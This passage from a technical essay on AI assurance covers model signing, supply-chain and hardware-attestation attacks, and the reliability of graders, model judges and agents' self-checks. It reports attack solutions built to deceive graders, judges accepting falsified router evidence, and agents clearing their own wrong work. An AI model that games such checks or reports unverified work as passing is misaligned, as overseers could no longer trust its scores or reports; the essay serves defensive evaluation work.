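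Comparing two parsers is weaker than a proof because it covers only the inputs somebody tried. It also misses errors that both parsers share, which are a real possibility when one developer has seen the other's code. Philipp says the Rust parser for one of the formats follows the older parser in another language. One pair of parsers in the project has never been compared. The parser for bit-level queries has no second version, so the project relies on review and on deliberately damaged copies to test it.

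Printing a formula and reading it back is a related test with the same weakness. On a mailing list, Kubota described a proof program, R0, that prints and re-reads all of its proofs twice and stops if the results differ. Adams replied that a system could print "true" as "false" and also read "false" as "true". Such a system would pass every test of this kind while showing people the opposite of what it had proved.

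**Hashing the exact text.** Matching hashes show that two steps worked on the same bytes, which rules out a file edited or regenerated in between. They don't show how either step read those bytes. Philipp's two steps worked on identical text when they disagreed about the crafted symbol, so their hashes would have matched. Hashing is still worth doing, because it takes little work and the other remedies don't detect a substituted file.

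What to hash depends on the claim. A language-model test should hash the token sequence the model received, since a hash of the original messages doesn't cover the template or the tokenizer. For the braking network, the loader should read the model file into memory once, then compute H and build the network from that copy. If it opens the file a second time to compute the hash, somebody could replace the file in between, and the signed statement would name a network the checker never read.

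## Signing services and hardware attestation

Once the loader has computed H from the same bytes it used to build the network, the laboratory can sign H and the verdict so that they reach outsiders unaltered. The signature also makes the verdict depend on organisations unrelated to the network, such as the company that runs the signer's login.

### Signing a model, step by step

The AI industry has only recently agreed on a standard way to sign models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used the format since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its own catalogue. The format works with ordinary keys and with Sigstore, a free public service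 that lets signers avoid storing a key. Signing and checking a model with Sigstore takes five steps.

A model is usually a folder of weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, so the signing program hashes each file and lists the hashes in a *manifest*. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from another industry group, recommends one signature over the whole manifest, because files signed separately can become mismatched. The reader must believe that nobody can find two files with the same hash, and that the manifest lists every file that affects the model's behaviour. An insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, so the Coalition advises producers to sign at both points.

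Next, the signer uses a secret key to sign the manifest. The reader must believe that nobody else could use that key. If the key lasts for years, the reader must also believe that it was stored carefully the whole time. Sigstore's *Security model* describes a signing program that creates a new pair of keys in memory, signs with the secret one, and then discards it so that it can't be stolen later. But the reader can't tell from a new public key alone who made it.

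The third step supplies that information in a *certificate*, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or program. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a token. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new key to the signer's email address or automated job. The certificate expires after about ten minutes. The *Security model* of PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, describes this as a trade-off between usability and trust. Signers no longer have to guard a key for years, but everyone has to trust Fulcio.

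Sigstore's *Threat Model* sets out what an attacker gains by taking over each party:

- With the signer's account, the attacker can sign as that signer.
- With the identity provider, the attacker can sign as any of its users.
- With Fulcio, the attacker can sign as anybody.
- With Sigstore's root keys, the attacker can impersonate all of its services, and the operators cannot recover.

Five keyholders at different companies and universities look after the root keys.

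In the fourth step, Sigstore records the certificate and the signature in public logs. Each log hashes its entries in a tree, with a single top hash representing all of them. Changing an old entry changes the top hash, so anyone who kept an earlier copy would notice. The logs make a signature from a stolen account visible but cannot prevent it. Sigstore relies on users to watch for certificates they never requested, so misuse may go unnoticed if nobody checks.

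The timestamp on a log entry is also the evidence that the signer used the certificate before it expired. Readers need this evidence because certificates last only minutes, and nearly all have expired by the time a reader sees them. Somebody who took over the log server could change the timestamp and make a late signature look valid.

In the last step, the reader runs a verification program that checks the certificate, the log entries, the time and the signature, and then recomputes the hash of each file. The reader also has to decide whose signature to accept. Anyone with a Google account can get a genuine Sigstore certificate, so a program that checks only that a signature is valid will accept a stranger's model. The tool announced in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes the expected signer and identity provider in its verification command.

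A key that comes from the same place as the model proves little, as with the laboratory's website. NVIDIA's instructions fetch the model, the signature and the public certificate from the company's catalogue service, so a reader should compare the certificate with a copy from an earlier visit or another source. The Coalition also advises readers to check again just before they load the model, since a file can change on their disk.

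### A valid signature on a wrong verdict

The Coalition's guidance covers claims about a model's hash, the process that produced the model, and the model's properties. The braking statement is about a property. If the laboratory's checker wrongly accepts a certificate for P, every step of Sigstore's process still succeeds, because the signature shows who made the statement, and the laboratory did make it.

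The Coalition accepts that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A reader who discovers a false claim can stop trusting the signer. That remedy works reasonably well for a test score on public questions, because a sceptic can rerun the test, but it works badly for the braking claim, which covers far too many sensor readings to test them all. The laboratory can help by publishing the property file, the certificate and the checker, and also signing their hashes, so that others can repeat the check.

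### A build system that signed malicious code

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for web developers. All 84 had valid attestations of where they came from. An automated job builds, signs and publishes each new TanStack version. SLSA (2026), a project that sets graded security requirements for build systems, reports that the attackers ran their own code inside this job and signed with its identity. The attestations correctly named the repository, job and build service.

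The build system lacked two kinds of isolation that SLSA Level 3 requires. A job that outsiders could influence shared stored files with the release job, and code in the release job could reach the signing credential. SANS Internet Storm Center called this the first documented attack of its type to ship malware with valid Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project replies that the build service never met Level 3, and that the attestations built into npm, the registry where the packages appeared, reach only Level 2. This is correct under SLSA's definitions, but someone who checks only the signature cannot tell whether the build service was well isolated.

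The release jobs that published the malicious files failed because a test step caught a problem, but by then the attackers had already used the credential. In the braking example, this would be like the checker rejecting the network after the signed statement had gone out. According to SLSA, an alert for anything published from a failed job would have revealed the attack within minutes. An assurance pipeline would be safer if it released the signing credential only after the checker accepts, and only to a process that runs none of the code under examination.

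The attack also reached OpenAI, whose *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware on two employees' devices gained access to source code repositories that held signing certificates for the company's apps. Six weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), a malicious version of another library had run in the job that signs the company's Mac apps. OpenAI concluded that the certificate used in that job had probably not been stolen, but treated it as compromised anyway.

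Replacing a key takes time because genuine software depends on it too. Each time, OpenAI gave Mac users about a month to update before it fully revoked the old certificate, since revocation would block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. In the meantime, the company looked for misuse by reviewing the record of *notarizations*, Apple's approvals of signed Mac software, as one would review a public log. It found no unexpected notarizations.

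### How a processor signs for the code it runs

An ordinary signing service knows only what somebody sends it. *Hardware attestation* narrows this gap by having the processor itself sign a statement about the code it is running. Some server processors can run code in a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, a protected area that the machine's operating system and administrators should not be able to read or change. The process works as follows:

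1. The processor hashes the code as it loads the code into the enclave. This hash is the *measurement*.
2. The reader sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. The code in the enclave requests a report that contains the measurement, the random number and a short piece of data of its own, such as a hash of its verdict.
4. The processor signs the report with a key that only the hardware can use.
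5. The reader checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one that the approved code should have.

To check the signature, the reader follows a chain of certificates. On an AMD server, AMD's intermediate key certifies the chip's key, and AMD's root key certifies the intermediate key. Nothing certifies the root key, so the reader has to accept it as AMD's. Intel's chain likewise ends in an Intel root key.

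The laboratory could run its model loader, its checker and the code that prints the verdict inside an enclave, and include H, P and the verdict in the attestation report. A reader would then know that this exact code reached this verdict about this file, and that nobody at the laboratory could have substituted a more favorable one. The checker could still be defective, because attestation identifies the program that ran but doesn't show that the program is correct.

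The reader also has to know which source code a measurement stands for. *Building a Browser-Native Verification Stack for Tinfoil* (Servan-Schreiber and Berra, 2025) describes how Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves with NVIDIA GPUs, handles this. Tinfoil records each release of its code in Sigstore's log. The user's browser checks the processor's report and compares the measurement with the logged release. Users still rely on the chip makers and on GitHub Actions, which compiles the code and also ran TanStack's release job.

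Tinfoil also has a problem that affects every web application. The server being checked sends the browser the code that does the checking, so a compromised server could send code that always reports success. The company is working with the Freedom of the Press Foundation on a browser extension that compares such code with signed manifests before it runs. Until the extension is ready, users can inspect the code or host it themselves.

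The same approach could suit tests of AI models, and "model property cards" already use it. An auditor could send secret questions into an enclave that holds secret weights, without either side revealing its material to the other. The report would establish that the agreed test program ran on the agreed model, but not that the questions measure safety or that the program graded the answers correctly.

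### TrustMee and what it leaves trusted

The program that checks processor reports is itself a risk. Each chip maker has its own report format, so a general-purpose checking service needs a separate module for each, and every module reads data that an attacker may have written. Trustee, a widely used open-source checking service, has eleven such modules. They run with full access to the service, so a flaw in the module for one obscure processor could corrupt the results for all the others.

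*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the evidence should arrive with the code that checks it, or with a pointer to that code. TrustMee runs this code in a sandbox that uses WebAssembly, a format designed for running untrusted programs in web browsers. Because an attacker could supply code that accepts false evidence, the service also hashes the code and records who signed it, and the reader's policy decides whether that code is acceptable for that processor. The supplied code must not influence which policy applies, since malicious code could falsely report that it checks a different chip.

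The design adds little delay. Checking an AMD report took 3.67 times as long as in Trustee, but the difference was under three milliseconds when the service did the cryptography outside the sandbox. Checking Intel reports was slightly faster than in Trustee, because the service used a different library in place of Intel's.

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues separate the trusted base for two claims. The claim that the service stays uncompromised requires trusting the service's general code and the sandbox, but none of the supplied code. They note that the sandbox's compiler has had two known flaws on ordinary PC and server processors that could have let a program escape. The claim that a particular verdict is correct also requires trusting the approved checking code for that one processor, because the sandbox does not stop safe code from giving a wrong verdict. Both claims depend on standard cryptography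 holding and the chip maker's certificates being sound. TrustMee also assumes that a processor cannot be made to sign a false report.

### Attackers who can touch the machine

Researchers showed in autumn 2025 that this last assumption can fail. Three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, each used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and under $1,000 for each of the others. The WireTap and TEE.fail teams recovered keys that Intel servers use in attestation, so they could sign reports for code that had never run in an enclave. TEE.fail also worked on servers with the newer DDR5 memory, and it undermined the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs.

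Intel and AMD replied that these protections are not designed to stop attacks that require physical access, and AMD said it planned no fix. That answer is reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly fears other customers or a dishonest administrator working remotely. It is much less reassuring for AI assurance, because a laboratory that attests to its own test results in its own data centre has physical access to the machine and a reason to want a good result. A regulator should therefore give more weight to a report from hardware that the laboratory cannot reach, such as a server at an independent cloud company.

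Agreements between countries also raise the question of whose chips to trust. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that international checks on AI training cannot depend on a handful of chip makers, and estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years. They propose *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone check that a computation happened as claimed without seeing its private details. During training, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results and an inspector's device would record traffic between the machines. The developer would later have to prove that randomly chosen steps were done as claimed.

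Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a proof of concept could be ready in about three years. They have not built the system, and existing systems of this kind have handled models with at most about 13 billion parameters, while the models they want to cover have hundreds of billions. Their design would also move trust to the recording device. In the stronger version, the inspector owns that device. The weaker version uses a network card that attests to its own software, which again requires trust in a hardware maker's key.

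### The signature scheme is an assumption

Everything so far assumes that nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key. Cryptographers can often show that forging a signature is as hard as solving a certain mathematical problem, but they only assume that the problem is hard, because many capable people have tried and failed to solve it. AI systems have greatly increased the number of capable attempts.

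In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

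A laboratory therefore cannot look up whether its signature scheme is among the weak ones. If it uses an older scheme, it should plan for the possibility that the scheme is weak. The safest change is to add a post-quantum signature to the existing one and have readers require both, so that a forger would need to break two unrelated schemes.

The newer schemes have also been attacked. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, but affected no production systems. On 30 November the company published a quantum algorithm that solves some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic still ranks both among the strongest public-key algorithms available, but says its long-term confidence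 in the mathematics they share has fallen (announcement reprinted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic say the weaknesses in their joint statement are unrelated to this work.

NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, a signature scheme whose security depends only on hash functions. Its signatures are large, from about 8 to 50 kilobytes, but negligible next to a model of many gigabytes. A signed manifest already relies on a hash function, so using SLH-DSA requires little additional trust.

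If somebody breaks a signature scheme, old statements signed with it become doubtful too, because a forger can backdate a forgery. An earlier entry in a public log would show that a statement predates the break. But the log's operator also signs the log, possibly with the broken scheme, so the reader would need copies of the log's top hash that independent monitors saved before the break.

Keys in hardware are harder to replace. The AMD and Intel reports described above carry elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government systems to prioritize quantum-resistant hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys and code from which a device's other checks start. Roots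 of trust may be impossible to update after purchase, so some operators will have to buy new machines.

### Fixtures for signatures

A laboratory can test most of this machinery with small fixtures. The ones below test the reader's verification program, each for a check that a programmer could easily leave out.

| Fixture | Right answer | Missing or wrong check |
|---|---|---|
| One byte of a model file altered | Reject | Program never recomputes the file hashes |
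| Genuine signature, wrong public key | Reject | Program accepts whatever key comes with the signature |
| Valid signature from an unexpected person | Reject | Program does not compare identities |
| Expired certificate, log entry made before expiry | Accept | Program compares the certificate with today's date |
| Expired certificate, log entry made after expiry | Reject | Program ignores the log's timestamp |
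| Valid signature moved to another model | Reject | Program does not tie the signature to the files |
| Extra file that the manifest does not list | Reject | Program checks only the listed files |

The two fixtures with expired certificates must be run together, because a program that ignores dates passes the must-accept fixture and a program that rejects every expired certificate passes the must-reject one. The signing service needs its own fixtures, such as a request to sign a verdict that no checker produced and a request to sign "verified" after the checker has returned a rejection. It should refuse both requests.

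These fixtures treat the signature algorithm as a black box. Project Wycheproof, which Google engineers published in 2016, tests the algorithm itself. It is a public collection of test inputs for common cryptographic algorithms, chosen to trigger known mistakes. A typical signature entry gives a public key, a message, a signature and the right answer, which is "valid", "invalid" or "acceptable". "Acceptable" covers cases where sound programs may differ, such as an outdated way of encoding a signature.

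A defect in Java shows why a collection of test cases like Wycheproof is useful. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, a signature is a pair of numbers, and the standard requires the checking program to reject it if either number is zero. Java versions 15 to 18 left out this check and accepted a pair of zeros as a valid signature on any message from any signer. Oracle fixed the defect in April 2022. Ordinary tests with good signatures and randomly damaged ones would almost never produce two zeros, but Wycheproof already included that case.

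No test fixture can detect a stolen key. The verification program takes only a public key, a message and a signature, and a thief with the secret key can produce the same signatures as the owner, so the program cannot reject the thief's without rejecting the owner's. Evidence of theft has to come from elsewhere, such as a log entry that nobody at the laboratory made, and someone has to look for it.

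## Graders: test scripts and model judges that decide a score

A signing service passes on whatever verdict it receives, and for most AI systems that verdict is a test score. Proofs about how large language models behave are rare, so laboratories give a model tasks and count its successes, as judged by a grader rather than a proof checker. Usually no later step rechecks the answers, so a score is only as reliable as the script or model that awarded it.

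A grading script might compare an answer with a stored one, run tests on code, or inspect the files an AI agent left behind. A *model judge* is a language model that reads the answer, or a record of the agent's work, and returns a verdict.

Wrong rejections do more damage in grading than in proof checking. People get no result when a proof checker wrongly rejects a certificate, but a grader's wrong rejection counts as a failure by the AI system and makes the published score wrong. Which errors are dangerous depends on the claim. If a laboratory says that its model gives good medical advice, wrong acceptances make the model look better than it is. If it says that the model is too weak to break into a company's network, wrong rejections make the model look safer than it is, and a grader that rejected everything would support this claim for any model.

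### Right answers marked wrong

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined 250 questions from four physics benchmarks on which graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. The physicists blamed the question or its reference answer in 143 cases, the grader in 95, and the model in 12. Of the 95 grader errors, 88 came from two benchmarks that grade by fixed rules.

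One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P, with a fourth ball resting on top. The model answered P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grader compared how the expressions were written and gave the model zero.

After the corrections, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the auditors dropped the faulty questions and the second score covers only 116 of the original 202.

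Making a grader more lenient can also let wrong answers pass. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a script that gave identical results on every run but marked correct answers wrong when they used unlisted wording. Adding the missing wordings changed 46 results from wrong to right, but each added wording could also match a wrong answer.

Fixtures can reveal weaknesses in a grader before they affect a score. *Scientific Agents* (2026) reports testing two sets of rules for grading biology answers on 32 invented answers that should fail. The standard rules rejected 16 of them, and a stricter set rejected 31. The stricter rules also accepted 16 of 17 correct answers. Applying them to the models' real answers changed no scores.

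### Why fixtures are the main evidence

Proving a checker sound requires a definition of a true claim. Lean's developers could prove con-leche sound because logic supplies that definition. No such definition exists for a task like "cancel the customer's booking and explain why". The grader's own list of conditions is often the most exact statement of success anybody has written, so proving that the script enforces them would not show that the conditions are right.

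A programmer could prove that a grader for the rope question never accepts a wrong formula, given a correct reference answer, because mathematics defines when two expressions are equal. For most tasks, though, the evidence for a grader consists of fixtures and comparisons with human verdicts. Both give error rates on a sample, so the rates depend on the choice of sample and on who decided the right answers.

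### VerifierBench

AI agents now also write graders, for instance to select training data. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do it. Its tasks come from existing benchmarks and require an agent to call the right software functions, bring an application into the right state, or repair code. The researchers prepared solutions with known verdicts for each task.

| Type of solution | Right verdict | Number |
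|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Accept | 222 |
| Valid variant, such as different formatting or another permitted method | Accept | 1,344 |
| Ordinary error, such as an unfinished or nearly correct solution | Reject | 2,629 |
| Attack, meaning a solution designed to deceive the grader | Reject | 798 |

Yin and colleagues assigned each verdict from the task's requirements before running any grader. They then screened both the cases and the benchmarks' original graders:

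1. They ran the original grader on every case and investigated each disagreement.
2. They repeated the runs to see whether any verdict changed.
3. They traced every verdict to an exact case and grader version.
4. They looked for identical inputs with opposite labels.
5. They confirmed that the cases would expose a grader that always accepts, always rejects, or accepts only the reference solution.
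6. They altered one condition in the original grader at a time and confirmed that some case revealed the change.

The screening removed 45 of the 267 initial tasks because of defects in the source benchmarks. In 35 of the removed tasks, all from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, the parser that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

Nineteen AI models then wrote a grader for each of the 222 remaining tasks without seeing the prepared solutions. Depending on the model, the graders accepted 21% to 70% of the correct solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the incorrect ones. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, and its graders accepted 67% of the correct solutions and rejected 95% of the incorrect ones. The graders accepted 1% to 14% of the attacks. They accepted the fewest correct solutions, 28% on average, in tasks about an application's state.

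Most of the apparent caution in these graders comes from rejecting everything. In the records of nine models that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from graders that rejected every solution to their task. Such a grader passes every must-reject fixture but is useless, because it cannot tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

In one task, a bank customer wanted to close a credit card. The agent's grader rejected any solution that used an operation outside its list of permitted ones. The list omitted a query that the task allowed and that only reads the customer's past disputes. The grader rejected all nine correct solutions, labeling this query an "unrelated or unsupported mutation".

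The agent had tested its grader, but its sample solution didn't use the query. Even that sample failed, because the agent had run out of permitted test runs. The agent delivered the grader anyway and acknowledged that the testing was incomplete. Yin and colleagues studied 16 graders with unjustified conditions like this one. For eight, the agent had tried only solutions that the mistaken condition allowed. For the other eight, no correct solution had ever passed the agent's own tests. The researchers picked these graders to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is.

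### Model judges

A model judge can recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing, which a script often can't. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, a judge agreed with human verdicts on 96% of decisions. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human.

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people assess 120 attempts at tasks in desktop software. A script that read the software's internal state matched the human verdict on 113 of them, while a model judge that looked mainly at screenshots matched it on 95. Some serious mistakes are nearly invisible on a screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that model judges agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as a check on file reading, but struggled to decide whether an agent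 had followed its instructions throughout a long log.

A model judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of error. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) planted errors in medical answers and measured how well three model judges could tell the altered answers from the originals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For wrong treatments, the plausible range for each judge lay between 0.66 and 0.83. For wrong numerical thresholds, it lay between 0.49 and 0.58, little better than guessing. A judge with good overall accuracy can therefore still miss the errors that would harm a patient.

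Judges can also be inconsistent. According to *Benchmark Factory* (2026), up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs. Inconsistency is easy to detect by repeating a run, but a consistent judge may still be wrong every time.

### Twenty-four altered files

In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) built a program that decides whether a change several AI agents made to a computer network has worked everywhere. It collects readings from the routers and marks the change complete only if it passes both a set of fixed rules and a model judge.

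The researchers took six files of readings from successful changes and made four altered copies of each. Each copy had one visible defect:

- an outdated snapshot;
- output from a command that was not on the approved list;
- a reading that a later reading contradicted;
- a monitoring summary presented as raw router output.

The program's fixed rules did not cover these defects, so only the judge could reject the altered files. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, each judged all 30 files three times, in random order and with no indication of which were altered. Both accepted the six clean files and all 24 altered ones every time.

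The two judges were perfectly consistent and never disagreed, but a program that accepts everything would have produced the same results. If the test had used only clean files, both judges would have had a perfect record.

Before the experiment, Zhang and colleagues had also written a simple rule-based checker for these four defects. It accepted all six clean files and rejected all 24 altered ones, but it would not recognise any other kind of defect. They conclude that fixed rules should handle any defect that people can define precisely. With only six tasks and two models, the experiment shows that judges can fail completely but not how often they do. The program limits the damage because its judge can block a change but cannot override a failed rule.

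### Human verdicts as the standard

Most figures for a grader's accuracy measure its agreement with people, who also make mistakes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 agent runs that human annotators had labelled successful and found that 8 were not. In one of the 8, the task was to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a mobile screenshot.

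If the labels are wrong, the measured error rate is wrong too. A judge that correctly rejected those eight runs would have been marked wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a way to correct for label errors if the human error rates are known, but it assumes that the judge and the human labelers err independently. That is doubtful for cases like the screenshot, which could mislead both.

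### Agents that check their own work

An agent that finishes a task usually runs some tests and reports that they passed. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable such reports are. They ran ten agents on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, which agents solve by typing commands. For each run, they rebuilt the first complete solution in a fresh environment, applied the benchmark's official grader, and compared its result with the results of the agent's own checks.

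The agents checked their work 99.53% of the time. Their checks detected 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and when a check reported an error, it was right 92.65% of the time. But when the checks found no error, only 51.52% of the solutions were correct.

The figure is low partly because most of the agents' first solutions were wrong. About 32 of every 100 were correct, and the checks cleared about 29 of those. They also cleared about 26 of the 68 wrong ones, so just over half of the cleared solutions were right. Stronger agents did not detect a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5 caught half of its wrong solutions, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B caught 70%, possibly because its errors were more obvious.

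Self-checking is still useful. The agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected, and their average success rate rose from 32% at the first solution to 57% at the end. However, an agent passing its own tests is weak evidence for an assurance pipeline, because the same misunderstanding of the task can shape both the solution and the tests.

The study itself relied on three model judges to locate the first solution in each run and classify the agent's checks. The judges were 77% to 87% accurate on 20 runs with human-checked labels, and their majority vote was used to reduce errors. The researchers also treated the official grader as correct. If version 2.1 has the fault with skipped tests that Yin and colleagues found in Terminal-Bench, some of the solutions they counted as correct were not.

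### Testing a grader on prepared outcomes

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for training agents that operate computers, whose developers test a grader before they use it. In one example, an agent must approve certain records and export a summary. The developers prepare several final states and work out the right verdict for each from the request and the starting data, without consulting the grader. A complete result or a permitted alternative should pass. A result should fail if it has the correct approvals but no export, has only some of the approvals, or changes protected records. If the grader disagrees with any of these verdicts, the developers revise it and repeat the tests.

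They also have an agent attempt the task. This trial can reveal missing files or unclear instructions, but a task that agents can complete may still have a faulty grader.

Prepared outcomes cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of, so it helps to examine real runs too. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used language models to search records of agents' work for flaws in the tests, such as unclear answer formats that can cause correct work to fail. They confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a random manual review would probably have missed. The method did not find every flaw, and its accuracy varied greatly between benchmarks.

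Wei and colleagues first test each OpenComputer grading script on prepared cases, some that should pass and some that should fail. Then they have a strong agent attempt simple tasks and compare the script's verdicts with a model judge's. In 450 such runs, the two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the script was at fault in 76 of them. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76. It could change only the grading code and its documentation, not the recorded run or the expected result. On the 120 human-assessed attempts, the scripts' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

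The judge was less accurate than the scripts, but comparing the two exposed errors in the scripts. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that no script could grade reliably, such as checking whether an arrow in a diagram joins the right two boxes. An OpenComputer score therefore does not measure performance on that kind of work.

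## How to build a set of fixtures for a trusted component

Developers who prepare outcomes with known verdicts can catch a faulty grader before it awards any scores. The same approach works for any trusted component that takes an input and returns a verdict, including checkers, parsers and signing services. It has five steps:

1. Write down each rule that the component must enforce.
2. For each rule, make a must-accept case and a must-reject case that differ in a single detail.
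3. Settle the right answers without using the component.
4. Turn every failure that anyone finds into a fixture, and keep it after the repair.
5. Run the whole set whenever the component changes, and also when its compiler, its libraries or its input format changes.

Choosing the detail in step 2 takes some care. With Philipp's four conditions on x and y, deleting condition 4 but keeping the certificate gives a must-reject case, but a checker could reject that file without doing any logic, just because the certificate mentions a missing condition. Changing condition 4 from "not x or not y" to "not x or y" tests the logic. The certificate then refers only to conditions that exist, but its last step no longer reaches a contradiction. It is easy to confirm that the checker should reject this file, because setting both x and y to true meets all four conditions. For larger formulas, Philipp confirmed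 that the claim was false by having a separate solver find a solution.

Philipp found that lrat-check, which comes with the proof checker drat-trim, accepted final steps whose listed conditions led to no contradiction, and even a final step that listed no conditions. The developers had fixed this defect before, but it had come back. Running a fixture from the first fix on every new version would have caught it.

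### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena runs Lean proof checkers on a shared set of test files. On 28 November 2026 it had 36 checkers, 97 files that checkers must reject, 150 that they must accept and 30 with no expected answer. In June it had 49 must-reject and 102 must-accept files, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*. Some of the new files come from soundness defects found in Lean's kernel over the summer.

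Many right answers in the Arena come from logic. If Lean's logic is consistent, nobody can prove False without adding an axiom, so a checker must reject any file that contains such a proof, even if every existing checker accepts it. Other answers come from the written description of the file format. Lean's export program numbers the items in a file consecutively, but the format doesn't require this. One file of about 300 bytes skips some numbers, and checkers must accept it, but sonanoda, an experimental variant of nanoda, rejected it.

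Some cases have no such outside authority. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, a discussion thread about the site, Breitner (2026) responded to a complaint that nanoda was losing a point for accepting a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. Nobody can use this to prove False, but the official kernel rejects such theorems. Breitner kept the test as must-reject because there was little besides the official kernel to serve as a specification, and nanoda's developer added the check the same evening. Breitner also asked whether the specification for other checkers is simply whatever the official kernel does, including its oddities. In practice, the Arena leaves 30 files undecided and ignores them in the score. They are corner cases with no known effect on soundness, and forcing an answer on them would have penalised checkers for differing from one program's behaviour.

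Many of the files come in pairs. For example, nat-lit-add and nat-lit-add-bad test the addition of specific numbers, and 32 checkers got both right. The checker canonical-min rejected both. It would look correct if tested only on nat-lit-add-bad, which must be rejected, but it probably never detected the error, since it rejects 64 of the 150 valid files. Another checker, tenet-jvm, accepted the bad file and rejected the good one in a pair about base-2 logarithms. Those were its only two wrong answers, so its developer knows where to look for the bug.

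### Wrong answers and missing answers

A checker in the Arena can also decline a file, for example because it doesn't support some feature of Lean. The Arena counts crashes and timeouts as declined. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, then by how fast they check Mathlib, and last by how many files they decline.

The number of correct answers doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. Con-leche and lazylean both correctly rejected 94 of the 97 invalid proofs, but con-leche declined to answer on the other three, while lazylean accepted them. The table lists wrong and declined answers separately for some of the 36 checkers.

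| Rank | Checker | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs declined | Valid proofs rejected | Valid proofs declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | con-leche | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 17 | official kernel, v4.35.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | overfull | 0 | 17 | 0 | 50 |
| 26 | lean4lean | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 28 | tenet-jvm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 32 | lazylean | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 36 | nanoclo-fortran | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

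The ranking can favor a checker that declines many files over one that answers them all. Overfull, a checker written in TeX, gave no verdict on 67 of the 247 scored files but ranks above lean4lean, which answered all of them and wrongly rejected seven. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-decline"* describes a dummy program that declines every file, and it would also rank above lean4lean because it never gives a wrong answer. Declining is safe, but someone choosing a checker should look at the declined column before the rank.

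Nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, 29 times in all. Only 14 of the 97 must-reject files caught a faulty checker, and one of those files caught six. The other 83 are still useful, since each could catch a future version of a checker that drops a check. Only one of the 14 comes from the tutorial, a series of 141 small files that each test one feature of Lean. Developers start with the simple tests when they write a checker, so nearly every checker now passes them.

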